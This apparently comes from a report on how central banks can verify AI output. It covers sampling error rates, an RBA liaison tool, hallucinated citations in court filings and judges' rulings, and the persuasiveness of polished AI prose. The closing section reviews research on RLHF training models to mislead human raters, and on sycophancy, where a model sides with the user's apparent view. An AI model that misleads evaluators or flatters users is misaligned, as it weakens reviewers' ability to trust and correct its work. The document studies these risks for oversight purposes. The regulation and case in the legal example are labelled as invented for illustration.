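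Spot checks of a single paper can easily miss errors. If one of a paper's 40 claims is wrong and the analyst checks ten at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the error. If two are wrong, she has about a 44% chance of finding at least one. Checking every material claim makes more sense. If there are eight of these, checking them all takes less work than checking ten at random and protects the decision much better.

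Random samples are more useful for judging the tool over many papers. Suppose a central bank tests n random outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence range. A pilot with 30 error-free summaries is therefore compatible with an error in nearly one summary in ten. The bank would need about 150 error-free results to show a rate below 2%, and about 300 to show a rate below 1%.

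These calculations assume independent errors, but real errors often share a cause. Suppose all 40 claims come from one table, and there is a 2% chance that the model misread the table's heading and got every claim wrong. The chance of any error in the paper is then only 2%, but if one occurs, all 40 claims are wrong. The average is still 0.8 errors per paper, so a central bank that tracks only the average would not notice the difference.

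Review is less effective when the checks share the model's errors. If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, only 4% get through. But if both work from the same AI summary, the second may miss the same errors as the first, in which case 20% get through. Adding more reviewers who rely on that summary would not help, but having one person check the test log might.

The 3/n rule is also less reliable when errors share a cause. Three hundred questions about ten banks' files may provide little more evidence than ten separate tests if the model tends to read a whole file either well or badly. The result applies only to the model version and the kind of document that the central bank tested. When the supplier updates the model, the central bank should repeat at least part of the test.

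### How the Reserve Bank of Australia tested its tool

Since 2001, staff of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) have held about 22,000 interviews with firms and other organisations about topics such as demand, wages and prices. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes software that searches the interview notes, sorts them by topic and extracts figures. Its topic model is small by current standards, with about 400 million parameters, and it classifies paragraphs without writing any text. Its error rates are therefore little guide to a chatbot's, but a central bank could test a chatbot in much the same way.

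The researchers had three experts label 600 paragraphs by whether they were about wages or labour, and treated the experts' consensus as the correct answer. They included extra paragraphs that were likely to be on the topic so that there would be enough to test, then reweighted the results to represent the full collection. They compared the language model with a simple keyword list on precision, the share of the paragraphs a method selected that were on the topic, and recall, the share of the paragraphs on the topic that the method found.

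| Compared with the experts' consensus | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Language model | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Keyword list | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Out of 100 paragraphs about wages or labour, the language model would miss 27 and the keyword list only three. An analyst who read only the model's selection would find 96% of it relevant and might conclude that the tool was excellent. The keyword list also had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall (0.93 against 0.83). The keyword list would be the better choice for a briefing on everything firms have said about wages, although the analyst would have to discard more irrelevant paragraphs.

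These results are probably close to the best case, because the notes follow a template, an editor reviews them, and wages are an easy topic to recognise. In a smaller spot check, the researchers found lower precision for topics that need more context, such as financing conditions.

The researchers tested the extracted figures separately. Staff had recorded firms' wage growth by hand for two decades, so the researchers could subtract the machine's figure from the human one for each interview. The two series had a correlation of 0.92 over time, and the average error was close to zero. But the average absolute error was 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, which is large for a firm whose wages grew by 3%.

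The tool is therefore much better suited to averages than to statements about one firm. The RBA speaks to about 75 contacts a month. If each gave a wage figure and the errors were independent, the standard error of the monthly average would be 140/√75, or about 16 basis points. But averaging would not remove the error if the model misread a common phrase the same way every time.

No comparable hand-recorded database existed for prices, so the researchers compared the extracted price series with official consumer price inflation and found a peak correlation of 0.77. This is weaker evidence, because two series can move together even when many individual figures are wrong. The price series also mixes past increases with expected ones, because none of the methods the researchers tried could usefully separate them. A committee member who sees the chart would need a note explaining this.

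Checking the output against its source does not reveal every problem. The tool measures tone with FinBERT, a model trained on financial news that people had labelled by its likely effect on a company's share price. FinBERT scores higher wage growth as positive, and it gave a sentence about very low wage growth −0.96 on a scale from −1 to +1. The researchers explain this and tell users to interpret the scores accordingly. A central bank worried about inflation could easily misread a "positive" wage score.

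The BIS reports that retraining language models on central bank speeches and research papers raised their accuracy on monetary terminology from roughly 50–60% to about 90%. About one answer in ten is still wrong, which may be acceptable in an index built from thousands of sentences but not in a quotation that goes to a rate-setting committee.

### When models agree with each other

Expert labels are expensive, so researchers often compare the results of two methods. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods work differently. In the RBA study, the wage indices from the language model and the keyword list correlated at around 0.75. That is reasonably good evidence, because a neural network and a word count have different weaknesses. Agreement between two language models trained on much of the same text would be weaker evidence, because the models are less independent.

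The problem is even clearer when one model provides both readings. In *Reading Copom's Tone*, Santos (2026) used a language model to score 80 statements by Copom, the committee that sets Brazil's interest rate. The model labelled 1,498 sentences as hawkish (favouring higher rates), dovish (favouring lower rates), neutral or irrelevant. In a separate step, it analysed each full statement for signals about the next rate decision. The two measures had a correlation of 0.719, but Santos warns that this correlation is not independent validation, because both measures come from language model prompts applied to the same documents.

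The Brazilian bank Itaú had a better starting point for the index that inspired this work. Its model drew on about a thousand sentences that economists had labelled, and Itaú compared the resulting index with actual interest rate changes. Santos also points out that his program saves old labels and sends only new statements to the model. Unless someone records the model version each time, a change in the index could come from a software update rather than a change in the committee's tone.

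Models can also agree because their training data covers later events. Ayivodji, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight*, measured the tone of more than 50,000 Canadian newspaper articles from 1977 to 2024 with word lists, FinBERT-type models and generative AI. They wanted to know whether media sentiment influences the Bank of Canada's interest rate. Because the rate also influences the media, they relied on earlier sentiment, which should not contain information about later events. The generative measure failed their validity tests because the model's training data overlapped with the study period. A model trained on text about the inflation of 2022 may interpret a 2020 article in light of it. Another model trained on the same text could make the same mistake and agree with the first.

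Gray and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Adding the interview data to the RBA's standard model improved its estimates of current wage growth by around 20%, but some of the data came from language models that did not exist for most of the period. The researchers therefore repeated the exercise with only the keyword indices, which do not have this problem. This tested the result better than running a second language model would have, and the gains were similar but slightly smaller.

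Models can also agree because the same ambiguity misleads them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test in which models continue sequences, contained a few items with a simpler solution than the intended one. One used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers but showed only five terms, all below ten, so they looked the same as the ordinary Fibonacci numbers. On such items, the models agreed on a wrong but reasonable continuation. An ambiguous heading in a bank's data could mislead several models in the same way. Another item in the test contained an arithmetic error made by the program that generated it, so central banks should check their answer keys too.

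A rough calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and each error is equally likely to be any of ten wrong answers. If the models agree, the chance that they are both wrong is about 1 in 800. Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a common cause that leads both to the same wrong answer. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong rises to about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 10 for a single model's answer. Agreement can help staff decide what to check first, but material claims still need an independent source.

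### Recent models on real work

If models were good enough, central banks could perhaps do much less of this checking. Epoch AI has tested models on work similar to that of a central bank's research department. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the group gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its own employees. Hong and colleagues call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it.

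Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A central bank that chose between them on benchmarks alone would not have known that GPT-6.2 Astra's work needed much more correction.

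Two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which are what a committee wants from a summary. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is another reason not to let a model grade itself. The tasks were few and reflect one organisation's standards, so the scores are only a rough guide to how the models would perform at a central bank.

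The top score rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month, so any fixed list of what AI can't do will soon be out of date. Epoch has dropped basic chart production from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Central banks could also decide task by task what to automate, by testing models on their own documents with known answers. Some charts will still be wrong, so someone should compare any chart that goes to a rate-setting committee with the data behind it.

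## Verifying AI output in legal work

Some legal checking is as mechanical as comparing a chart with the data behind it, which anyone can do. The rest requires a lawyer to think the question through again, because a legal argument rests on statutes and judgments, and two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a judgment supports the argument.

Lawyers at a central bank work out what the law allows it to do. They draft supervisory measures and the reasons for them, negotiate contracts with suppliers, defend the bank in court and advise its board. In the EU, lawmakers must consult the ECB on draft laws in its field, and the ECB's lawyers help write its opinions. Some of these texts go to readers who will look hard for mistakes, such as the lawyers of a supervised bank that has received an order, but an internal memo on whether the central bank has the power to act may never get that scrutiny.

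### Where AI can help a legal department

The European System of Central Banks (ESCB), which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the EU, discussed AI for in-house legal departments at its legal conference in September 2024. The ECB published the papers in *ESCB Legal Conference 2024* (2024). In his paper, Antonio Riso, who heads a section in the ECB's legal department, wrote that a department that waits for the technology to settle risks becoming obsolete. He mentioned tools that retrieve earlier legal advice, review large numbers of documents and do legal research. He was giving his own views, and mostly described what AI might do for lawyers in general.

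For an opinion on a draft law, a generative AI tool could list the existing provisions that the draft would change and find earlier opinions on similar drafts. In a contract negotiation, it could mark each clause that differs from the central bank's template. In these cases, the lawyer has the documents and can check the result against them. Asking a tool what the law is carries more risk, because the answer may rely on a source the lawyer has never seen, or on no source at all. Riso recommends giving the model verified text and having it put that text into another form, instead of letting it answer from its training data.

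Confidentiality limits what lawyers can ask an AI tool. In its guide to generative AI, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2025) tells lawyers to keep client data out of these tools unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Inspection files are at least as sensitive as client data. But a research tool without access to the file can only explain a provision in general terms, so the lawyer has to work out whether it applies to the bank under inspection without the tool's help.

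### Why legal claims are harder to check than numbers

Researchers at the Reserve Bank of Australia could test their tool against labels that three experts had agreed on. Many legal questions have no agreed answers to test against. Bart Verheij, a professor of artificial intelligence and argumentation, gave some reasons at the ESCB conference, drawing on research from the 1980s. Rules guide legal reasoning without fully determining it, and legal terms are open to interpretation. A question can have more than one answer, and the answers can change over time.

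In an example from Verheij, Mary's bicycle is stolen, John later buys it, and both claim to own it. In many legal systems, the outcome depends on whether John bought it in good faith, and a price far below market value suggests that he didn't. A draft that left out the price could state every rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about who owns the bicycle.

Verheij also tried ChatGPT on a small standard case about compensation for damage. It listed the legal conditions correctly and even handled an exception, but he pointed out that users don't know when it works. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that problem remains.

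### Checking one passage

A lawyer who relies on a citation has to know that the source exists, that it says what the draft claims, that it is still good law and that it applies to the facts. She also has to look for sources that the draft should have cited and didn't. Suppose she asks a language model for the legal basis of the order against the bank with the weak data centre, and it produces this passage, in which the regulation and the judgment are invented:

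> Under Article 12 of the Resilience Regulation, the supervisor may order a bank to restore payment services within four hours. In Case 214/21, the court held that repeated test failures justify such an order even without a real outage.

She first looks up the regulation and the case number in the official databases. If the case isn't there, or turns out to be a trademark dispute, the citation is fabricated. An ordinary web search is a weaker check because it may lead to another AI-written text with the same false citation. The database check takes a minute or two, and software can do much of it.

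Next she reads the judgment. The words about test failures may appear in a paragraph where the court summarises the supervisor's argument before rejecting it. Or the court may have said that repeated failures can justify an order if the bank has also missed a deadline for repairs. Both would be misgrounding. A program that only matches quotations would miss the first kind, because the words are in the judgment.

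The judgment may also be out of date. A higher court could have overturned it, or the legislature could have amended Article 12 last spring to give smaller banks six hours instead of four. A quotation from the old text would still be accurate, but an order to a small bank to restore services within four hours would have lost its legal basis. A model that answers from its training data is most likely to miss changes that are recent. The lawyer needs the version in force on the day the supervisor adopts the order.

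She cannot look up whether the judgment in Case 214/21 applies to this bank, so she has to compare it with the inspection file. The bank in that case may have processed card payments for a whole country and failed all its tests, while this one has a few thousand customers and had some of its tests postponed rather than failed. If a colleague could reasonably reach a different conclusion, her opinion should say so.

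The passage could satisfy all of these checks and still mislead the board by omitting a later judgment that requires the supervisor to consider a milder measure first. The lawyer couldn't detect that omission from the two sentences alone, so she has to search without relying on the draft. She could go through every judgment that cites Article 12, or have a colleague spend an hour drafting the bank's appeal.

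An AI tool can help with this search if she asks it for the strongest authorities against the order. The CCBE warns that these systems tend to agree with what the user seems to want, so "Confirm that we can do this" is a poor prompt. No search can prove that nothing is missing, but if she notes which sources she checked, a second lawyer can spot any she missed.

### EU law in several languages

According to the ECB's conference programme, all language versions of an EU act of general application have equal legal force and convey the same meaning. In practice they can differ. Chiara Zilioli, then head of the ECB's legal services, wrote in the conference book that having several authentic versions inherently increases the risk of discrepancies. Financial legislation is especially prone to them because it sometimes uses terms that don't exist in certain languages.

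A lawyer can therefore quote the English version of a regulation word for word and still misstate the law. The English text of the invented Article 12 refers to restoring "payment services". If the German text used a phrase closer to "access to accounts", a bank might argue that it complied once customers could see their balances. EU courts resolve such conflicts by considering the rule's purpose and context, so neither wording would settle the matter on its own.

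Having a model translate the German version into English is a doubtful check, because the model has probably seen the official English text in training and may reproduce it, which would hide the difference. Someone who reads legal German should compare the two versions directly. A legal department can do this for the few words on which an order depends, though not for every provision in every official language. The comparison should always include the language in which the bank will receive the decision.

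### How often legal research tools are wrong

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial tools that search a legal database before they answer. Some questions resembled those in bar exams, and others depended on the jurisdiction or the date. The researchers counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and its sources supported it, so their "hallucinations" include citing sources that don't support the answer, as well as fabrication.

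| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about one answer in six, Westlaw in one in three and Practical Law in a little under one in five. When Practical Law gave a complete answer, it was wrong about half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for Lexis+ AI. Practical Law's overall rate was close to that of Lexis+ AI because it gave complete answers to fewer than four questions in ten. Westlaw's answers were the longest, and a longer answer contains more statements that can be false.

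UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives the resulting range of 17% to 33%, citing the 2025 law journal version. These figures are historical, so a central bank shouldn't use them to estimate the error rate of a tool it buys today. It would learn more by testing the tool on questions its own lawyers have recently researched, and by counting incomplete answers separately from wrong ones, as Magesh and colleagues did.

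Court records confirm that specialist tools still fail, but the records can't show how often. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. Three US entries from 28 and 29 April 2026 name a LexisNexis product or its competitor CoCounsel as the tool the lawyer used. Together, the three filings cited 11 non-existent cases. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that, judging by Charlotin's data, specialist tools seem more reliable than general chatbots.

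### What the courts have found

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor. The growth may be slowing. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, though reporting delays could explain some of the fall.

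With few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. It lists failures that were discovered, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or how many errors went unnoticed.

Knowing the types of error is more useful to a central bank than knowing the total. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal services company, of 3,609 AI errors in court filings. Invented cases made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed almost half of the errors. The true share of misrepresentations and false quotations is probably higher, because judges notice invented cases most easily.

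In June 2025, England's High Court dealt with two cases together, *Ayinde v Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. The lawyers in *Ayinde* had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred the lawyers to their regulators.

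A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a US lawyer's first draft of a brief, The Straits Times reports. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the brief, to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a course.

Government lawyers make such errors too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the judge agreed with the opposing party that a federal attorney's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented what courts had held.

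### The judges who withdrew their rulings

Two US federal judges issued rulings with errors of this kind in the summer of 2025. These cases are closer to a central bank's situation than cases involving careless litigants, because in each one a public official issued a binding text.

On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the company CorMedix. According to Grassley (2025), the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee, the company's lawyers then wrote to Neals objecting that his opinion credited the defendants with statements they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals withdrew the opinion. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that he later issued a corrected one with the same result.

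Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes on 20 July. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who did not appear in the case, according to a second letter by Grassley (2025). The state's lawyers objected two days later, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

In October, after Grassley had asked about AI, the judges explained what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, although his office prohibited generative AI for research and drafting. Staff had heard of this rule only by word of mouth, and he has since put it in writing. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both offices normally put drafts through several reviews, including citation checks, but each judge said that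 an early draft had gone out without them. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

If that is right, the two rulings are little evidence of how well careful reviewers catch AI errors, because nobody had carefully reviewed the drafts. They do show that an office with a sound procedure can still issue a text that never went through it.

A skipped review less easily explains the error in Wingate's corrected order, which still cited a non-existent case. His later injunction incorporated that order by reference. The error came to light only at the appeal hearing, according to the appeal ruling as quoted in HotAir's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on a partisan blog. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeals court set aside the injunction on 22 October 2026 and gave the case to a different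 judge. The court also strongly criticised Wingate's legal analysis, so the false citation was not the only reason.

A central bank could easily repeat this mistake, because supervisory decisions often refer to earlier ones. When someone finds a fabrication in a legal text, staff should recheck the whole text and every later document that relies on it, because correcting only the errors the other side listed leaves any others in place.

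In both cases the opposing lawyers, who had good reason to look for errors, found the first ones. Even so, the citation in Wingate's replacement order remained until the appeal. A central bank's internal opinion may have no opposing lawyer to check it, so the department has to appoint someone to look for errors before the board relies on it.

Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts make it hard to cite a case that doesn't exist and let the reviewer read the cited passage immediately, but they don't help find a contrary judgment that nobody cited.

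Other decision-makers have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma judge admitted that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two non-existent cases. Charlotin also lists a Quebec arbitral award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the award relied on non-existent authorities.

### Old duties or new rules

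Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered adopting one and received 13 comments from judges, professors and practitioners. Many of the comments called the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to file accurate information, so the court only reminded lawyers to review their filings (Fifth Circuit, 2026). One US state instead amended its court rules to require lawyers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate (UNC Law Library). This check does not establish whether a cited judgment is still good law or fits the facts of the case.

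The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes stricter interim guidance for judges and their staff. It cautions against delegating decisions to AI, recommends independent verification of all AI output, and calls for extreme caution when a legal question is new. The last point is relevant to central banks, which often apply recent financial laws that no court has yet interpreted. In such cases there are few judgments for a model to draw on or for a reviewer to check its output against.

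The CCBE advises lawyers to verify output before using it "where the use case requires". This wording allows harmless uses, such as tidying up a meeting note, to go unchecked, but it also lets a busy lawyer decide that a particular memo doesn't need checking. Felicity Bell, an Australian scholar of the legal profession, set a stricter test at the ESCB conference. In her view, lawyers may ethically use AI only if they verify the output that goes into their work or have overwhelming confidence in the system. The error rates that Magesh and colleagues found would make such confidence hard to justify.

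### The case for avoiding these tools

*Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) argues that lawyers should not use generative AI until fabrication and overreliance are both completely solved, which the author considers impossible. In the article's account, fabrication is built into language models, and their fluent text encourages lawyers to trust it. A decision-maker who relies on invented material cannot credibly justify the outcome, so legal requirements for explanation and human oversight become a formality. The article adds that checking the output can take more effort than doing the work by hand.

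For a legal department, the most practical concern is how much effort checking takes. In a hypothetical memo that needs 12 judgments, a lawyer working by hand spends five hours finding and reading them and three hours writing. With AI she gets a draft in minutes, but she still needs perhaps three hours to read the cited judgments, two to search for missing ones and one to correct the text, so she saves two hours. If four of the judgments turn out to be useless and replacing each takes 45 minutes, she ends up an hour behind. In practice, much of the apparent saving comes from not reading the judgments.

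Supporters of AI in legal work can reply that lawyers working without it also miss judgments and misquote them. A tool that links each statement to its source could make checking faster, and an office that required checking might then do better than one without AI. Bell's paper offers some support from lawsuits in which lawyers must search huge collections of documents. More than a decade ago, researchers showed that machine learning supervised by lawyers found nearly all the relevant documents much faster than people did, and with fewer errors. But that software sorted existing documents rather than writing text, and lawyers could measure its accuracy by sampling.

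Newer tools also try to make generated text easier to check. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, a 2026 paper on summaries of sworn testimony, treats fabrication as unavoidable and therefore focuses on showing the reader which claims lack support and which facts the summary leaves out. Gultekin-Várkonyi also cites an experiment in which explanations reduced overreliance if they made checking easy enough. Links to sources should help for the same reason, but the tools Magesh and colleagues tested still made many errors even though they searched legal databases.

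Judge Neals had prohibited generative AI in research and drafting, and its errors got into his opinion anyway. Gultekin-Várkonyi credits him with detecting them, but his letter shows that the defence lawyers did. A central bank that bans these tools would therefore still have to check citations. Both judges' offices already required checks, but each issued a draft that had skipped them. A legal department could prevent that by setting its document system to block a paper from going to the board until a named lawyer has confirmed that the checks were done.

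With that safeguard, AI is a reasonable choice for comparing contracts, sorting documents and suggesting judgments to read. Lawyers have much more reason for restraint when the question is new or they don't know the field, because they are then least able to notice what the draft has left out. Riso warns that a department that hands all its groundwork to AI may later have fewer people who can check the result, because junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing that work.

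## Why persuasive AI text needs stricter review

A busy official can't check every draft equally closely, and a clear, well-organised memo is the easiest to approve after a quick read. This used to be a reasonable shortcut, because people who wrote a careful memo had usually thought carefully about the subject too. But a language model can write good prose in seconds, whether or not the work behind it is sound. If readers have been treating good prose as a sign of good work, they now need other checks, because the prose is much weaker evidence than it was.

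The argument for stricter review applies most to text that recommends something, such as a memo urging the board to make a bank hold more capital. A persuasive memo can mislead the reader and also convince them that no further checking is necessary, whereas a wrong figure in a table misleads them about one fact.

### What a polished memo tells the reader

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 80% of the memos that reach a committee are sound. Before AI, authors polished 90% of the sound memos and 30% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a polished memo is sound:

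P(sound | polished) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 92%

If authors use AI to polish 95% of both sound and unsound memos, the chance that a polished memo is sound falls from about 92% to 80%, which is what the committee would have assumed without considering the writing. Out of every 100 memos the committee receives, the number that are polished but unsound rises from 6 to 19.

Bad writing also stops being a useful warning. Before AI, only about 36% of the unpolished memos were sound, so they deserved a second look. With AI, the committee receives five unpolished memos in every 100, and four of those are sound. If it still checks only the unpolished memos, it will find one unsound memo and miss the other 19.

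In the example, polish used to be three times as common among sound memos as among unsound ones. To replace that signal and get back to 92%, reviewers who pass every sound memo would also have to catch at least two thirds of the unsound ones.

AI may improve the work itself, for example by finding an error in an analyst's code. If it raised the share of sound memos from 80% to 92%, the committee would be no worse off than before, even though it couldn't judge a memo's soundness by its polish. But a central bank can only find out whether its memos have become sounder by checking the substance of some of them.

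### Do readers judge work by its prose?

Economists judge the same research more favorably when it is better written, at least when they read quickly. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors spend about six hours improving the writing in each of 30 papers by economics PhD students. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, half in the original version and half in the edited one, without knowing that any had been edited. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

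The economists spent only about five minutes on each paper, which is longer than many board papers get, but the result is weak evidence about careful refereeing. Part of the higher rating may also be fair, since an argument that is easy to follow is easier to assess.

Length can also make AI text more persuasive. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one part of the study, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

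The researchers measured this ability by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to mean much. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75, so they contained useful information about reliability that the text left out. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording matched those probabilities. A central bank therefore shouldn't treat a confident tone as evidence of the model's internal confidence unless tests have shown that the two go together.

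### What happened when good prose became cheap

Job applications show what happens when AI can write text that used to take effort. A tailored application signaled ability because able workers could write one with less effort than weaker workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. Before language models, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

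After language models spread, tailoring an application no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to involve less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that, on the real site, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply fell by 52% after the AI tool arrived, and by more among experienced employers. Employers instead gave more weight to workers' past records, which are harder to fake but put newcomers at a disadvantage.

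In science, polished writing may even have become a mild warning sign. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Among papers without signs of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to get published, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to. The study can't show that AI caused this, its method for detecting AI use is imperfect, and it covers papers only up to June 2024, when models were much weaker.

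Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation. A central bank could do the same by trusting any memo from a respected department. That would be a poor substitute for checking, because the department may have used the same tool under the same deadline as any other.

### What makes AI text persuasive

AI text seems to persuade mainly through the number of facts it offers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models that was instructed to argue for a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, and models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Tailoring the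 argument to the individual added less than one point.

The more persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all set-ups. Participants in those conversations therefore saw between six and seven inaccurate claims, instead of about one.

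The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is mildly encouraging for a central bank, because a reviewer can remove a memo's false claims without making it less persuasive. But a memo with more claims is more convincing and takes longer to check, so a reviewer who spends the same time on every memo will check the most convincing ones least thoroughly.

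More recent models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed and compared it with debaters who had since received coaching. Under those limits, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

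The participants hardly noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this does little to help a committee that votes within a week of reading the memo.

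An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), gives weaker support. In it, 900 people debated another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without that information, the odds were 22% higher, but Salvi and colleagues considered this estimate too uncertain to show a difference.

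The study originally reported that the personal information made a significant difference. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the P value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The much larger UK study also found only a small benefit from personal information, so a memo doesn't need to be tailored to its reader to be persuasive.

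All these experiments used conversations, but a memo is a fixed text. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The experiments' results therefore probably overstate the effect of reading a memo, but they are more relevant to an official who discusses the memo with a chatbot before the meeting.

### Training on human approval

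Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Raters can only reward what looks right to them, so the training might make wrong answers more convincing without making them rarer.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. Training the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) barely improved its accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

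This evidence now looks weak. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a version on the forum LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general point that such training rewards misleading people. The mechanism remains plausible, but a central bank shouldn't use the 2024 figures to estimate how often AI text would mislead its own reviewers.

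### A memo for someone with a preferred answer

The same kind of training can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to support the view the user seems to hold. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training on their ratings will make the model agree more. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or wordy.

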